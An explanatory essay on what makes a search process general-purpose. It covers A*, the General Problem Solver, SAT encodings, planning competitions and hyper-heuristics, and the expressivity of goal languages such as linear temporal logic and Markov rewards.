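# What Makes a Search Process General-Purpose Rather Than Domain-Specific

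## What is a search process, and what would make it general-purpose?

A search process is a procedure that takes a problem or goal and returns a plan or solution meant to satisfy it. For example, satellite navigation software takes a driver's destination and returns a route. Some search processes handle only one kind of problem, while a general-purpose search process takes problems or goals from a wide class and returns plans that do well on them.

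Computer scientists have worked on such programs since at least 1971, when the Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, one of the earliest, to plan for a robot named Shakey (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024, *Introduction to AI Planning*). More recently, AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, have asked whether a neural network could learn general-purpose search through training. The two groups don't always mean the same thing by "search", let alone by "general".

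### Finding a route on a road map

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced the A* ("A-star") algorithm and illustrated it with cities joined by roads. Most of the vocabulary of planning applies to this example. A state is a situation the traveller can be in, which here means being in a particular city. An action, here driving along one road, leads from one state to another. The goal is the condition to meet, such as being in Seattle, and a plan is a sequence of actions that gets there from the start. A domain is a family of problems that share the same kinds of objects, actions and rules, such as all route-finding on road maps. An instance is one problem in the domain, such as getting from Los Angeles to Seattle.

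Aiello and Georgievski write this down as a model with five parts: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states, a set of actions A, and a transition function δ, where δ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan is a list of actions that leads from s₀ to a goal state when applied in order. Nothing in the model is specific to roads, and their example is a person who has to pick up the keys, open the door and leave the house.

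A* keeps a list of "open" cities, which it has reached but not yet explored from. For each open city n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The estimate h is a heuristic, meaning a rule or estimate that tells a search which options to examine first or to ignore. For roads, Hart and his colleagues suggested the airline distance to the goal. At each step A* takes the open city with the lowest f. If that city is the goal, it stops. If not, it adds the city's neighbours to the list and corrects g wherever it has found a shorter way.

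Suppose roads run from the start S to A (length 3) and B (7), and from A to B (3) and C (2). These four lengths come from an illustration in the 1968 paper. To complete the example, suppose roads also run to the goal T from B (5) and C (12), and the airline distances to T are 6 from A, 4 from B and 8 from C.

| Step | City taken from the list | Open cities afterwards, with f = g + h |
| --- | --- | --- |
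| 1 | S | A: 3 + 6 = 9; B: 7 + 4 = 11 |
| 2 | A | B: 6 + 4 = 10; C: 5 + 8 = 13 |
| 3 | B | T: 11 + 0 = 11; C: 13 |
| 4 | T | stop: the route is S, A, B, T, with length 11 |

A* never explores onward from C, even though C is nearer to the start than B is. It would if h were zero everywhere. *A Scalable Heuristic for Fastest-Path Computation on Very Large Road Maps* (2018) explains that a zero heuristic turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm, an older and notoriously slow method, while a perfect heuristic lets A* reach the goal with no wasted search. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that if h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* returns a shortest route.

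The same code takes any start and end point on any road map. It is retargetable, meaning that it can be given a different goal and will search for a path to it with the rest of the process unchanged. But it can't moderate an online debate. Airline distance is no guide to calming an argument, and somebody would first have to supply an encoding that specifies the states of a debate, how a moderator's actions change them, and the cost of each action. The search loop alone, without the atlas and the airline distances, is much more general. Hart and his colleagues listed telephone routing, circuit-board layout and mechanical theorem-proving among the problems that amount to finding a path through a graph.

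### A goal goes in, a plan comes out

The debate example comes from *What's General-Purpose Search*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022). It opens with the job of an administrator of the web forum LessWrong, who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate debates. He did most of these tasks only once, but did them decently. Wentworth took this as a sign that people have some general-purpose ability to solve problems, and tried to describe the planning part of it.

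By his definition, a general-purpose search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. It uses consequences only to check the output, by working out what the plan would bring about and scoring that result against the goal.

Wentworth's definition covers only planning, not gathering information, building a model of the world, carrying out the plan or noticing that it needs revision. Alex Turner, commenting on the post as TurnTrout, suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name, but Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A*. The process has to solve only a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. Requiring it to solve every problem would be too demanding. Aiello and Georgievski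 note that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even in a finite, fully visible world where every action has one certain outcome. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Wentworth doesn't say how broad the range of problems must be, and much of the disagreement about generality is over that question.

He wrote the post because "search" had made people think of a different process, which LessWrong writers call babble and prune. This process repeatedly generates candidate solutions and discards the bad ones. People who pictured search this way noticed how wasteful it is and concluded that training would probably not produce networks that search.

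Wentworth thinks people plan by narrowing down their options, rather than by imagining complete plans and ranking them. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store has a tight calendar, so she looks for a free slot first. There are a dozen stores around, so the choice of store can wait. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a trip towards the end of the day. Each of these thoughts rules out an enormous number of possible trips without her looking at any of them. He says route-finding is similar. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, A* works out how to reach intermediate cities such as San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland, rather than producing whole routes and grading them.

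The argument is mainly about efficiency. A plan made of ten choices with ten options each has ten billion possible versions, and if only one works, babbling will take a very long time to find it. If the choices can be settled one at a time, a hundred checks are enough. Leon Lang objected in the comments that settling each choice seems to need some babbling too, and that chess players sometimes run through candidate moves. Wentworth mostly accepted this, and replied that babbling is fine once the problem has been reduced to a few dimensions, but that most of the work is in reducing it.

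Wentworth probably overstates the contrast in the case of A*. The algorithm generates partial routes rather than whole ones, scores each with f, and leaves the worst unexplored, as it did with C in the table. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, counts A* among the processes that generate candidates, evaluate them and refine. It agrees with Wentworth, though, that people usually do something else, such as looking for the threats that any good chess plan must deal with.

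### Solvers and learners

Wentworth's definition doesn't specify where the plan comes from. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, sorts AI programs by this. Each program he compares computes a function f that maps an input x to an output f(x). A learner derives f beforehand from data or experience and then applies it quickly. A solver needs no training and instead receives a model of the problem (a description of the states, actions and goal, or their equivalent), from which it computes f(x) for that one x when asked. For example, A* with a road atlas is a solver, while a network trained on millions of past journeys to output the next turn would be a learner.

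Geffner compares two programs that play Atari video games. DQN is a neural network that learned to play them by trial and error. IW(1) is a planner that uses the game's emulator to search possible futures breadth first, dropping any state that doesn't make some feature of the game true for the first time. This keeps the number of states it explores proportional to the number of features, whereas in plain breadth-first search the number would grow exponentially. The two programs play about equally well. DQN needs a great deal of training but then reacts at once, while IW(1) needs no training but has to search before each move, for about half a second in one version. Geffner concludes that solvers are general in a way learners can't be, because a solver can take on a new problem from scratch if it is given a suitable representation of it, whereas a learner needs experience on related problems.

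A solver is general only over problems that can be represented in its type of model, and that range can be narrower than it sounds. Nau (2007), in *Current Trends in Automated Planning*, reviewed the simplifying assumptions behind classical planning, such as a finite world that changes only when the planner acts, and observed that exploring Mars and bending sheet metal satisfy none of them.

Geffner's assessment of learners is also dated. In 2018 he listed fixed-size inputs as a basic restriction of neural networks. Networks since then accept a description of a new task as part of their input, so a function learned from experience can do a solver's job. Geffner also pointed to a hybrid, AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and uses a trained network to guide a tree search. Knowing whether a system is a solver or a learner tells us how it gets its answers, but not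 how many kinds of problem it can answer.

### Does a search have to weigh its options?

Oliver Sourbut, in a comment under Wentworth's post, argued that the definition is slightly too general to be useful. His example is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. Given a table of measurements X and a list of outcomes y, the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible are

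β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

whenever the inverse exists. A problem goes in, and the best possible answer comes out, for any X and y of that sort. Yet the computer only inverts a matrix and multiplies. It considers no alternatives, and Sourbut would call this a powerful heuristic and not a search.

To fix this, Sourbut reserves the word "search" for algorithms that evaluate or otherwise weigh proposals. In the least-squares case, any search happens earlier, when someone decides to use the formula. That person notices what kind of problem it is, recalls matrix inversion as a candidate method, judges that it will work, and then applies it. For Sourbut, this can count as a search even with only one proposal, because the person could have rejected it, for example if the data had too many dimensions for inversion to be practical.

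This rule would exclude the formula, a table of stored answers, and a network that maps each goal directly to an action without comparing anything. It would include A*, which compares open cities at every step. The drawback is that inputs and outputs are no longer enough to tell whether a trained network searches in Sourbut's sense, so someone has to look inside it.

Wentworth could partly answer this, as Sourbut anticipated, by saying that least squares may not handle the fairly broad range of goals the definition demands. That seems right, because the formula takes any data but has a fixed objective. It doesn't give the line that minimises the largest single error, for example. But breadth is easy to add. A system that recognises the type of problem and picks from a few hundred such formulas would handle a respectable range of goals without doing anything that looks like deliberation. So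 weighing options and handling many goals are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. "General-purpose" refers to the second, which makes Wentworth's definition the more useful starting point, though it covers some things many people would hesitate to call search.

### Many goals or many environments

A search process can have breadth over goals, over environments, or both. A navigation program that can plan a route to any address in one country handles many goals in a single environment. A program that could also plan in a warehouse, a card game or a chemistry laboratory would have breadth over environments, since the objects and rules differ in each.

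Wentworth argues that breadth over goals should be easier to achieve than breadth over environments, because heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the exact goal. Straight-line distance helps in planning nearly every road trip, whatever the destination. For a busy person, "find a free slot first" works for meetings, workouts and groceries, because her constant shortage of time limits most things she might want to do. Someone with plenty of free time would need a different rule. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis drew a similar distinction between coping with unfamiliar tasks in a known environment and with entirely unfamiliar environments, and suspected that pressure to do the latter is what shaped human intelligence.

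A search process can handle many environments by taking a description of the environment as input. A domain-independent planner contains no code for any particular domain. Instead, it reads a description, which someone has to write, of the actions and their effects, along with the start and the goal. *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (2025) describes such planners as software that can solve a planning problem it has never seen before.

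Researchers have looked for the mark of generality in several places:

- One program solves many unrelated problems with no change to its code.
- The language for stating goals is rich, so that users can ask for many different kinds of outcome.
- The process breaks a goal into subgoals, and perhaps calls itself on each of them.
- It generates its own heuristics for each new problem, for instance by first solving a simplified version, and doesn't depend on rules that somebody wrote for the domain.
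- It spends more computation on harder problems.
- It succeeds on goals unlike those it met during its design or training.

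## Does solving many unrelated problems with one program show generality?

Solving many unrelated problems with one program is the oldest criterion on this list. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they hoped would handle a wide range of tasks. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes one version in detail.

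GPS uses means-ends analysis, which later researchers classed as a "weak method" because it assumes so little about the problem. It repeats these steps:

1. Compare the current object with the goal object. If they match, stop.
2. Pick the most important difference between them.
3. Look up that difference in a table of operators (actions) that might reduce it, and choose one that GPS hasn't tried yet.
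4. Apply the operator. If the object doesn't meet the operator's conditions, make meeting them a subgoal and work on that first.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new object.

In one of Newell's examples from symbolic logic, GPS has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using only permitted rewriting rules. Leaving out any false starts, the solution runs as follows.

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operator that reduces it |
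| --- | --- | --- |
| R and (if not P then Q) | the two halves are in the wrong order | swap the sides of an "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | "if-then" where the goal has "or" | rewrite "if not A then B" as "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | none | stop |

Nothing in the five steps is specific to logic, but GPS couldn't start on this problem until somebody had written what Newell called a task environment. This defined the objects (here, logical expressions) and the operators. It also included a routine for detecting differences, a ranking of the differences by importance, and the "table of connections" that GPS consults in step 3, which links each difference to the operators worth trying. That table is a set of heuristics, and whoever fills it in already knows a good deal about how to solve problems in the domain.

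According to Newell, the core of GPS took about 4,700 words of computer memory, the task environment for logic about 2,100, and the one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle about 900. In that puzzle, six people cross a river in a two-person boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The core, which both tasks shared, therefore made up about 60% of the problem-solving code. This figure probably overstates GPS's generality, because a table of connections takes up very little memory however much thought went into it.

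Newell also worked out what adding a third task, proving trigonometric identities, would require. He chose it because it resembles logic, and many of the logic routines could be reused or adapted. GPS would still need a new table of connections, a new ranking of differences, and new routines for reading and printing expressions. One operator, which simplifies expressions such as x + x, had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version of GPS. Whether a minus sign was treated as joining two terms or belonging to one would affect which old routines still worked. Newell remarked that "basic decisions about representation can affect everything else." He thought chess would be much harder to fit, and that adding any task still required an intimate knowledge of how GPS worked.

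### Eleven tasks for GPS

George Ernst took up the problem in his doctoral thesis, which became the book *GPS* (Ernst and Newell, 1969). He and Newell extended the program to eleven kinds of task. Seven were puzzles: missionaries and cannibals, a father and two sons crossing a river, the Tower of Hanoi, measuring water with jugs, a monkey trying to reach bananas, turning over three coins, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other four were symbolic integration, proving theorems in first-order logic, parsing sentences, and continuing a series of letters. They wanted breadth and made no great effort to have GPS do any of these tasks especially well.

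Ernst and Newell concluded that representation was the main difficulty, which they had also examined in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). The program's internal representation has to be rich enough to express every task. But it must be simple and uniform enough for the same few methods to work on all of them, because GPS must be able to compare any two objects, find their differences and apply operators to them. These requirements conflict because a richer representation lets in more tasks, but the routines for comparing objects must then handle more kinds of object.

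GPS's eleven tasks were an impressive number for the 1960s, but each had its own differences and table of connections. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a course note from the University of Texas, describes the aim as a general mechanism that could work on an unfamiliar subject once someone supplied the specialist knowledge it needed. That description seems fair, and it leaves open how much of the success was due to GPS and how much to the knowledge.

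### One solver for everything in NP

Counting the tasks a program solves is even less informative if we can translate one task into another. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is whether a van can make all its deliveries within 100 kilometres. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula containing true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a computer can translate any problem in NP into such a formula in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

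A SAT solver can also solve many planning problems. Geffner notes that classical planning with a fixed limit on plan length is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. So if generality were just the number of problems a program can solve, a single SAT solver would be extremely general.

A program that can only colour graphs could still solve many unrelated problems. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and colouring it means giving different colours to any two nodes that share an edge. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete, so with the right translator the program could schedule nurses, route vans and check circuits. Most people wouldn't call it a general-purpose problem solver. Counting the problems it solves must therefore overstate its generality, because someone else had to work out how to turn each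 problem into a graph.

A small encoding shows where that work happens. Take three nodes A, B and C, with edges A–B and B–C, and two colours, red and blue. Let the variable a be true if A is red and false if A is blue, and define b and c in the same way. The formula is

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The first bracket rules out A and B both being blue, and the second rules out both being red. The other two do the same for B and C. A SAT solver might return a = true, b = false and c = true, which means red, blue, red. If we add an edge between A and C, we also have to add (a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c). Now no values make the formula true, because a triangle needs three colours.

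Nothing in the solver refers to colours or edges. The person who wrote the formula chose what the variables stand for, turned the rule about neighbours into brackets, and noticed that with only two colours, "not red" can stand for blue. This shortcut fails with three colours, and the obvious encoding of the triangle then needs nine variables (one for each pairing of a node with a colour) and twelve brackets.

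The encoder did a modest share of the work here, but it can do much more. A program can easily test whether a graph is two-colourable by colouring one node red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on until every node has a colour or two neighbours share a colour. An encoder could do all of this first, then pass on the formula "a" if it succeeded or "a ∧ ¬a" if it failed. The SAT solver would answer correctly every time, but the encoder would already have solved the problem. Cook's requirement that the translation take polynomial time doesn't prevent this, because two-colouring takes polynomial time too. For NP-complete problems, an encoder with that time limit can't do all the work unless P = NP, but it can still do a large part of it.

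### Charging for the encoding and the tuning

Any result on a domain depends on the solver, the encoding, and any settings tuned for that domain. If the encoding and settings change each time, ten successes show that the solver can solve ten kinds of problem with separate expert help for each. To judge how much credit the solver deserves, we have to account for the encoding and settings too. We can either fix them, by choosing one input language and one set of parameters before anyone sees the test domains, or let them vary and report the hours, code or training that each domain took. We should then judge generality by the effort needed to add the next domain. For GPS, we learn more about this from Newell's trigonometry exercise than from the list of eleven tasks.

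Someone always has to state the problem, so a general-purpose solver can reasonably expect to be told what the actions do and what counts as success. Advice about how to solve the problem should count against its generality, and the table of connections in GPS is mostly such advice.

The line between describing a problem and hinting at how to solve it isn't sharp. Suppose we add the requirement "a" to the two-colouring formula, which forces node A to be red. This doesn't affect whether the formula has a solution, because swapping the colours in any valid colouring gives another valid one. But it halves the number of assignments to consider. The requirement is a hint from someone who noticed the symmetry, even though it looks like another fact about the problem. Two correct descriptions of the same problem can therefore give a solver very different amounts of help, which is a good reason to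 have someone other than the solver's author write the description.

The "one program" condition has a similar difficulty, because anybody can put a chess engine, a route finder and a timetabling package into one file, with a switch that picks between them. The code doesn't change from one problem to the next, and the bundle handles three unrelated domains. But it fails on a fourth, so the obvious test is a domain the programmers didn't know about.

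### How planning competitions enforce the rule

The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, is probably the best-established test of this kind. Its problems are written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard input language for domain-independent planners. The organisers of the 2026 numeric tracks, whose problems involve quantities as well as true-or-false facts, required each planner to take exactly three inputs: a domain file, a problem file, and a name for the output plan file. That left entrants no place to put advice about a particular domain.

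Teams had to submit their source code by 15 May, and the organisers kept the domains secret until the evaluation. Each team could enter two configurations per track, but they had to differ in substance, not just in a few parameters. Teams could repair planners that crashed, and the organisers would check that the repairs changed no parameters.

*International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) describes the same three categories for problems without numbers. The tracks used seven domains, including Rubik's Cube and the pencil puzzle Slitherlink, with 20 problems in each. In the optimal track, a planner scores a point for each problem it solves with a plan of the lowest possible cost. The satisficing track accepts any valid plan but gives lower-cost plans higher scores. The score is the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the planner's own,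 so a plan with a cost of 50 scores 0.8 if the reference plan's cost is 40. The agile track rewards speed.

These totals measure breadth only roughly. A planner that solves all 20 problems in four of the seven domains and none in the other three scores 80, while one that solves 11 in every domain scores 77. The first ranks higher, although the second is more general in the sense that matters here. To see whether a planner fails in some domains, we would need its score for each domain, especially the lowest.

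In 2000 and 2002, the competition also had a separate track for planners with hand-coded knowledge of the domains. In 2008 it added a track for planners that learn domain knowledge.

 

Fern, Khardon and Tadepalli (2011), in *The first learning track of the international planning competition*, explain that entrants could not change their code or parameters after seeing the training domains. The programs could adapt to a domain, but only without human help, so the tuning counted as part of the program.

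No single combination of search algorithm and heuristic is best on every classical planning domain, so some teams enter planning competitions with portfolios, which run several algorithms in turn. A portfolio resembles three separate programs put in one file, but it is more legitimate because its designers choose the components using old domains, and new domains then test whether those components still work well.

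Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, got distinguished planners from past competitions running on modern computers and compared them with current ones on problems from several competitions. They found steady progress over 28 years. Running old planners on newer problems is also an unusually clean test of generality, because nobody could have tuned a 1998 planner for a domain invented in 2018.

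### Games and hyper-heuristics

General game playing applies the same idea to games with opponents. In the competition that began in 2005, a program received a game's rules in a formal language shortly before the match and had to play without human help. A later, related competition, General Video Game AI, ranked programs in 2014 on ten games that the programmers had never seen.

The first Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge, in 2011, drew the line between general and specific code in a different place. In *The Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge*, Burke, Gendreau and colleagues call this line a "domain barrier". Below it, the organisers supplied the representation of each problem, a way to score solutions, and, in each of the four practice domains, around ten simple heuristics for altering a solution. A heuristic might make a random change, or destroy part of the solution and rebuild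 it. The entrant's program, a hyper-heuristic, sat above the barrier and chose which heuristic to apply next. It had access to changes in the score, but not to the type of problem it was solving, such as bin packing or staff scheduling.

Entrants to the Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge could practise on four domains: bin packing, personnel scheduling, flow shop (ordering jobs through a series of machines) and Max-SAT (satisfying as many parts of a formula as possible). The organisers added two hidden domains, the travelling salesman problem and vehicle routing with time windows. The challenge's *The Results* (2011) gives the final rules. Each program ran 31 times on each of five instances per domain, for ten minutes a run. The organisers ranked the programs by their median result and awarded points as in Formula 1, with 10 for first place and 8 for second, down to 1 for eighth.

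AdapHH, the winner among 20 entries, scored 181 out of a possible 300 points, or about six per instance, which is what third place earns. The runner-up scored 134. AdapHH was clearly the best all-rounder, but the scores only compare entrants with each other, so they don't show how any of them would have done against a program written for one domain.

The result also applies only to the upper layer. Somebody would have to write another set of heuristics before AdapHH could work on a seventh domain, whereas a planner would need only a description of the domain. The organisers later released a program for comparing new hyper-heuristics with the 2011 entries, and the Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge calls the results a "benchmark of generality". It is a weaker test now than it was in 2011, because the domains that were hidden then are now known.

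### When are two domains unrelated?

All these counts assume that we can tell one domain from two. Take a planning domain in which trucks carry parcels between cities, and replace the words with ships, crates and ports. If the actions and their effects are otherwise the same, a planner that ignores names faces exactly the same problem, and solving it again is no further evidence of generality. (Language models don't ignore names, and Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that renaming hurt their performance.)

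Some duplicate problems are harder to spot. In one game, two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. If you write the numbers in a magic square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. Every position and move in one game therefore has a counterpart in the other. A program that reads both sets of rules has shown some breadth in what it can read, but its search has handled only one game.

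However, we can't treat all translatable problems as duplicates, or the thousands of known NP-complete problems would count as one. The matching in the number game is much tighter because it pairs positions with positions and moves with moves, so any strategy for one game works unchanged in the other. A translation from van routing to SAT guarantees only that the answers agree, and a good rule of thumb for routing vans may be useless on the resulting SAT formula.

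Most pairs of domains are partly related. The two hidden domains of 2011 are closely related, because vehicle routing with one van, no capacity limit and no time windows is essentially the travelling salesman problem. Two of the eleven GPS tasks are river crossings. Each of these pairs should count as more than one domain but less than two.

One practical way to judge whether two problems are unrelated is to check whether the same methods succeed on both. Coles, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition*, point out that different planners may do best in different situations, so they recommend diverse benchmarks. A second domain adds little information if planners always rank in the same order on it as on the first. If tuning a planner for one domain makes it worse at the other, success on both with the same settings is much better evidence of generality.

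Even a diverse set of domains includes only problems that can be written in the competition's language. The 2026 numeric tracks allow only linear conditions on quantities, so a planner could win without ever being tested on a goal that depends on the product of two quantities.

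## How does the language for stating goals limit a search?

A search process can pursue only the goals that its users can state to it. A driver can give a basic navigation program an address, but can't ask for a route that passes a pharmacy, then a school, and never uses the motorway. Such a route may exist, and the map may show everything needed to find it, but the program lacks a rich enough goal language, meaning the set of goals that users can state and the rules for stating them. If generality means handling many goals, enriching the goal language seems an obvious way to increase it.

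### From one destination to a sequence

In the simplest goal language, each goal names a single target state. If a robot is in a building with ten rooms and the state is just the room it is in, the language can express 10 goals.

A richer language lets a goal be a set of acceptable states, such as "any room with a window". Each of the ten rooms is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible goals, excluding the empty set, which no plan could satisfy. A* needs hardly any change to handle these goals. On a road map, it would stop at the first acceptable city it took from its list, and h would be the airline distance to the nearest acceptable city.

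A goal could also be an ordered sequence of three sets of rooms, such as a room with a window, then a room with a printer, then an exit. There are 1,023³ such sequences, or about 1.07 billion, though some express the same goal because a stage that accepts all ten rooms requires nothing. The robot's current room is no longer enough to determine whether it has finished, because it may have skipped a stage. The usual solution is to include the number of completed stages in the state. This increases the number of states from 10 to 40, and an ordinary search can run on the enlarged map.

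A classical planning goal is typically a list of facts that must be true in the final state. Three lights that can each be on or off have eight possible states, which form 255 non-empty sets, and any of these sets could be a goal. A list of facts can describe only 27 of them, because each light must be on, must be off, or doesn't matter. "Exactly one light is on" isn't among the 27, so stating it requires a language with "or".

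### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions on a whole sequence of events. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give its grammar in one line:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ

A formula φ is either a basic fact a, such as "the robot is in room A", or built from smaller formulas. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The other four operators concern time.

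| Operator | When the formula is true | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X φ (next) | φ is true at the next step | X *off*: the alarm is off one step from now |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | F *goal*: a car in a valley eventually gets to the top of the hill |
| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | G *up*: a moving cart keeps a pole balanced |
| ψ U φ (until) | φ becomes true at some point, and ψ is true until then | *closed* U *clear*: the door stays closed until the room is clear |

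"Reach A, then B, and never enter C" is written as F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c. A robot satisfies this formula if it goes from the hall to A, later reaches B, and never enters C. If it visits B before A, it must return to B after A to satisfy the formula.

Operators can also be nested. F G *up* is true if a pendulum eventually swings upright and stays there. Geffner's example goal "visit rooms 5 and 7 forever" is written G F r₅ ∧ G F r₇, which means that at every moment, another visit to each room is still to come. No finite plan can satisfy that goal. For finite plans, researchers use a version of LTL on finite sequences. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) show in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* that this version can express operators such as "always", "sometime" and "sometime-after" from PDDL3, a later version of the standard planning language.

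### Rewards, and a task they can't express

An LTL formula is either true or false of a sequence of events, so it can't make one failure worse than another. Reward functions can, because they use numbers. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the designer usually supplies a Markov reward. This is a number for each step that depends only on the state before, the action and the state after. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

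r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

According to the "reward hypothesis", maximising total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing an action in each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that no Markov reward function can capture some tasks in some environments. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

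The reason is easiest to see in a smaller case, which has the same structure as one of their examples. A courier alternates between two shops, starting at either with equal probability, and pays by cash or card at each. The task is to use a different method at each shop. Let the rewards at the first shop be a for cash and b for card, and at the second shop c for cash and d for card. Up to a constant factor, the four policies are worth:

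| First shop | Second shop | Value | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cash | card | a + d | yes |
| card | cash | b + c | yes |
| cash | cash | a + c | no |
| card | card | b + d | no |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. LTL can express the task easily: at every step, if the courier pays cash, the next payment is by card, and vice versa.

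Some of the counterexamples are less interesting than this. In one, the two policies that the reward fails to separate differ only in a state the agent never reaches, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also points out. But inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in small environments, Markov rewards almost always failed to express some of them. They failed more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

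The limit depends on what counts as the state. If the state also records how the courier last paid, a Markov reward of 1 for switching is enough. Reward machines, small automata that change the reward function in response to past events, supply this kind of memory. Another fix is to use several Markov rewards. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that together they can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the courier, one reward could count cash payments and the other card payments, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored at least half the maximum on both.

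### Seventeen formalisms compared

The most expressive kind of goal is an arbitrary ranking of all policies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses such rankings to compare 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and linear temporal logic. It defines formalism A as at least as expressive as formalism B if, in every environment, A can produce every policy ordering that B can. The paper determines whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

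Neither LTL nor Markov rewards can express everything the other can. LTL can express the courier's task, which Markov rewards can't. For the reverse case, suppose a machine has three buttons, and its owner prefers someone to keep pressing the first rather than the second, and the second rather than the third. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give that ranking. LTL can't, because in a world without chance a formula is either true or false of each policy's behaviour, so it can sort the three policies into only two grades. The comparison of formalisms therefore gives a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. (Strictly it is a preorder, because some of the 17 are equally expressive.) Five of the formalisms, including LTL and reward machines, can each express something that none of the other four can.

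LTL and Markov rewards also treat "never" differently. Suppose a robot in a safe room can stay or leave, and can't come back. Under G *safe*, a policy that always stays scores 1. A policy that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step scores 0, because it will eventually leave, and a policy that leaves immediately also scores 0. With a reward of 1 for each step in the room and γ = 0.9, the three policies score 10, about 9.90 and 0. Subramani and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can reproduce the LTL ranking, because a tiny change in a policy can make only a tiny change in its discounted total. This may not count against rewards, since most people would prefer a robot that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk at each step to one that walks straight out.

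*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they can't express conditions on infinite sequences. This is correct for conditions that are either true or false, but reward machines, unlike LTL, can rank the three buttons.

Direct rankings of policies can express everything, by definition, but they are impractical as an input format. In the ten-room building, with two actions in each room, there are 1,024 deterministic policies. The number of possible rankings has more than 2,600 digits, and most of those rankings have no description much shorter than the full list. It is also doubtful that anyone would want many of them. Subramani and colleagues note that when only finitely many courses of events are possible, giving each one a score is enough for any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern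 axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choices between gambles. The courier's task needs only scores of that kind, so it is a reasonable goal that Markov rewards cannot express, but the case for using much more expressive languages than these scores is weaker.

### What a richer language costs

Subramani and colleagues didn't assess how hard each formalism is to optimise, though they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Results from planning give some idea of the difficulty, though Geffner's list concerns richer models of the world. Classical planning is already PSPACE-complete. Planning with uncertain outcomes and a partly hidden state is 2-EXP-complete, so the worst-case time for a problem of size n grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion at n = 5.

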